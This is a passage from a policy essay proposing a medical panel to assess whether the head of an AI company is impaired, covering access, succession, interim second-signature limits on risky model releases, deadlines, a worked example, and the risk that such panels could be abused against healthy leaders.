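Money makes false reports more tempting at a company than in the White House. Reuters' article on KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. If news of an inquiry lowered the share price by 5%, shareholders would lose $75 billion, and anyone who had bet against the shares would profit. The panel should accept only signed, first-hand accounts with dates, and require each author to declare any financial interest in the outcome. The panel's members and staff should not trade the shares.

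### Access and refusal

Newman's colleagues could not reach a medical finding without her cooperation. A panel for an AI company would therefore need the head's advance consent to an examination, access to the head's medical records, and the right to question employees without their managers present. Executive contracts already include the first two.

The panel would also have written evidence that is usually unavailable in a president's case. Technology companies conduct much of their business in writing, so the examiners could compare what the head decided on Monday with what he remembered on Thursday. They should treat polished messages with caution, because an AI model may have drafted them, and a head who can no longer follow an argument might still send out a clear summary of it. The examiners could ask him to explain a decision with his normal tools in one session, to see how well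 he works with help, and to explain the same decision without them in another.

The head of a company might refuse to be examined, and the consequence should be the same whatever his reason. A charter could suspend his authority after seven days of refusal and restore it as soon as he attended. The panel would make no finding about his health during the suspension. Congress cannot do this to a president, but a company and its chief executive can agree to it in a contract. A founder would find the rule easier to accept if he had chosen one of the examiners. The rule would also remove the advantage a president gains from delay, because the head, not the company, would be losing time.

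### Who takes over, and what the head can still do

The head of an AI company should name an acting chief executive in advance, to avoid a fight like the one over Redstone's successors. The charter should bar changes to that choice once the panel opens a case. Confidential lists like those of Anthropic's founders protect the people on them from office politics, but the panel's chair should have a sealed copy so that employees can learn whose orders to follow without waiting for lawyers. The named successor should not be able to open a case.

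Taking away all the head's authority at the first report would be too harsh, since many reports will turn out to be wrong. He could keep his title, his pay and most of his work during the review. He should not be able to dismiss directors, panel members or witnesses, sell control of the company, or change who will vote his shares. The most dangerous decisions would need a second signature, including decisions to release a more capable model, remove its safeguards or send a copy of it outside the company.

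At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could provide the second signature. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. At other companies, the acting chief executive or a safety committee of independent directors could sign. A second signature prevents the worst mistakes of an unwell head while the doctors are still assessing him, and it does little harm if he is well.

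Newman's case has lasted more than three years, so every stage needs a deadline. The chair could have two days to decide whether a report deserves an inquiry, and the panel could have another 14 days to reach a decision. If the panel misses its deadline, the restrictions should end, although it could extend them once, for another 14 days, if three members thought the impairment was probably serious. If the leader is in a coma, two doctors could certify it within an hour and the successor could take over without this process.

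The head should have his own lawyer and doctor from the start, which Sterling did not have when his wife's doctors examined him. He could appeal to a court or an arbitrator within a month. The transfer would stay in force during the appeal, as it did in Sterling's case. But nobody should be able to do anything irreversible, such as selling the company, before the ruling, because a successful appeal could then come too late. A head who believed he had recovered could ask for a new examination every 90 days. If the panel agreed, he would return without the board's permission, though an ordinary board could still dismiss him for the usual reasons.

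### An example from first report to decision

Imagine a listed AI company whose founder and chief executive has 60% of the votes. She accepted a panel three years ago, when the company was raising money, and the panel's doctors have examined her every year.

Suppose the head of an AI company approves the release of a new model on a Monday in March. On Wednesday she asks why nobody has brought her the decision, and on Friday she angrily denies having made it. The company's head of security, who has seen two similar episodes since January, writes to the panel's chair, attaches the messages and discloses his shares in the company.

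The chair speaks to a second witness and opens a case on day 2. She informs the founder, the lead independent director and the named successor. The founder keeps working, but the release now needs the safety committee's signature as well as the founder's, and the committee waits to sign.

The founder is furious and suspects that the head of security wants her job. She still agrees to be examined, on her lawyer's advice and partly because one of the panel's five members is a neurologist she chose. On day 6 she spends the morning on memory and reasoning tests. In the afternoon the examiners brief her on an imaginary security breach, with two advisers who contradict each other. She spots the contradiction at once and explains sensibly whom she would believe. The next morning she remembers neither the breach nor the advisers. Her score on delayed recall had been normal the previous spring. A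 scan on day 8 shows several recent small strokes.

On day 14 the panel votes four to one that she cannot currently run the company. The former chief executive on the panel dissents, arguing that a good chief of staff could make up for a poor memory. The other four reply that she has twice reversed major decisions without knowing it, and that her staff could not stop her. The panel's decision is partly a judgment about the job, so the panel should not consist only of doctors.

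The successor takes over the same day, and a retired judge the founder had named begins voting her shares. Within four business days, the company tells investors that the founder is on temporary medical leave, without giving a diagnosis. She does not appeal. Three months later, her memory has improved, she still remembers all of a new briefing the next day, and she returns to work.

The process is most likely to fail on day 0. The head of security reported his own chief executive, who could dismiss him until the case opened. He had to trust the chair to keep his letter confidential, and many people in his position would have waited for a fourth episode. The charter could forbid the company from punishing anyone for a report made in good faith, but the panel would probably still learn of most illnesses late.

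### A healthy person who is dangerous

Suppose instead that the founder remembers everything. Her safety team tells her that the new model might help amateurs build a biological weapon. She understands the warning but orders the launch anyway because she thinks a competitor is about to release something similar. If the panel examined her and found no impairment, it would have to clear her, no matter how much the decision frightened its members.

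For anyone mainly worried about reckless leadership, the most serious objection to a medical panel is that the heads of AI companies are mostly middle-aged, and a disastrous decision by a healthy one may well be more likely than one by a sick one. The panel's designers may therefore be tempted to widen the standard to cover anyone who shows dangerously poor judgment.

Several groups could use such a panel against a chief executive. Investors could describe one who delayed a profitable model as irrational. A competitor could encourage former employees to report one who was merely difficult. A government could treat a refusal to sell it a model for surveillance as evidence of instability. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia that hardly anyone outside the Soviet bloc recognised, and some of those dissidents spent years in psychiatric hospitals. An AI company's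 panel would have nothing like that power, but it could give the same false medical authority to one side of a policy dispute. It might also force out cautious leaders as easily as reckless ones, since either can look unreasonable to people who disagree with them.

The better remedy is to limit what any head can do alone, whether ill or well. A company could permanently require a second signature for the most dangerous decisions, since the rule does not depend on a diagnosis. Parts of this already exist. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the founder's launch in the example, if its members are willing to oppose the founder. loops reports that Anthropic's trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives it time to act through its directors. A rule about decisions is also harder to abuse than a rule about people, because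 a rival who persuaded a committee to block one release would delay a product without removing the chief executive.

If a head ignored such a rule, the board could dismiss her for the breach. It would be judging recorded conduct and taking responsibility for the decision, and would not need doctors to make the dismissal look scientific.

This reply is weakest at the companies where the panel would otherwise be most useful. Musk can elect most of SpaceX's directors, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, and a board chosen that way is unlikely to dismiss him for overriding a safety committee. A special share could protect the committee's veto if a founder agreed to issue one. Otherwise, only outsiders such as regulators and courts could restrain a healthy founder who holds a majority of the votes, and they would need a law that covered the decision itself.
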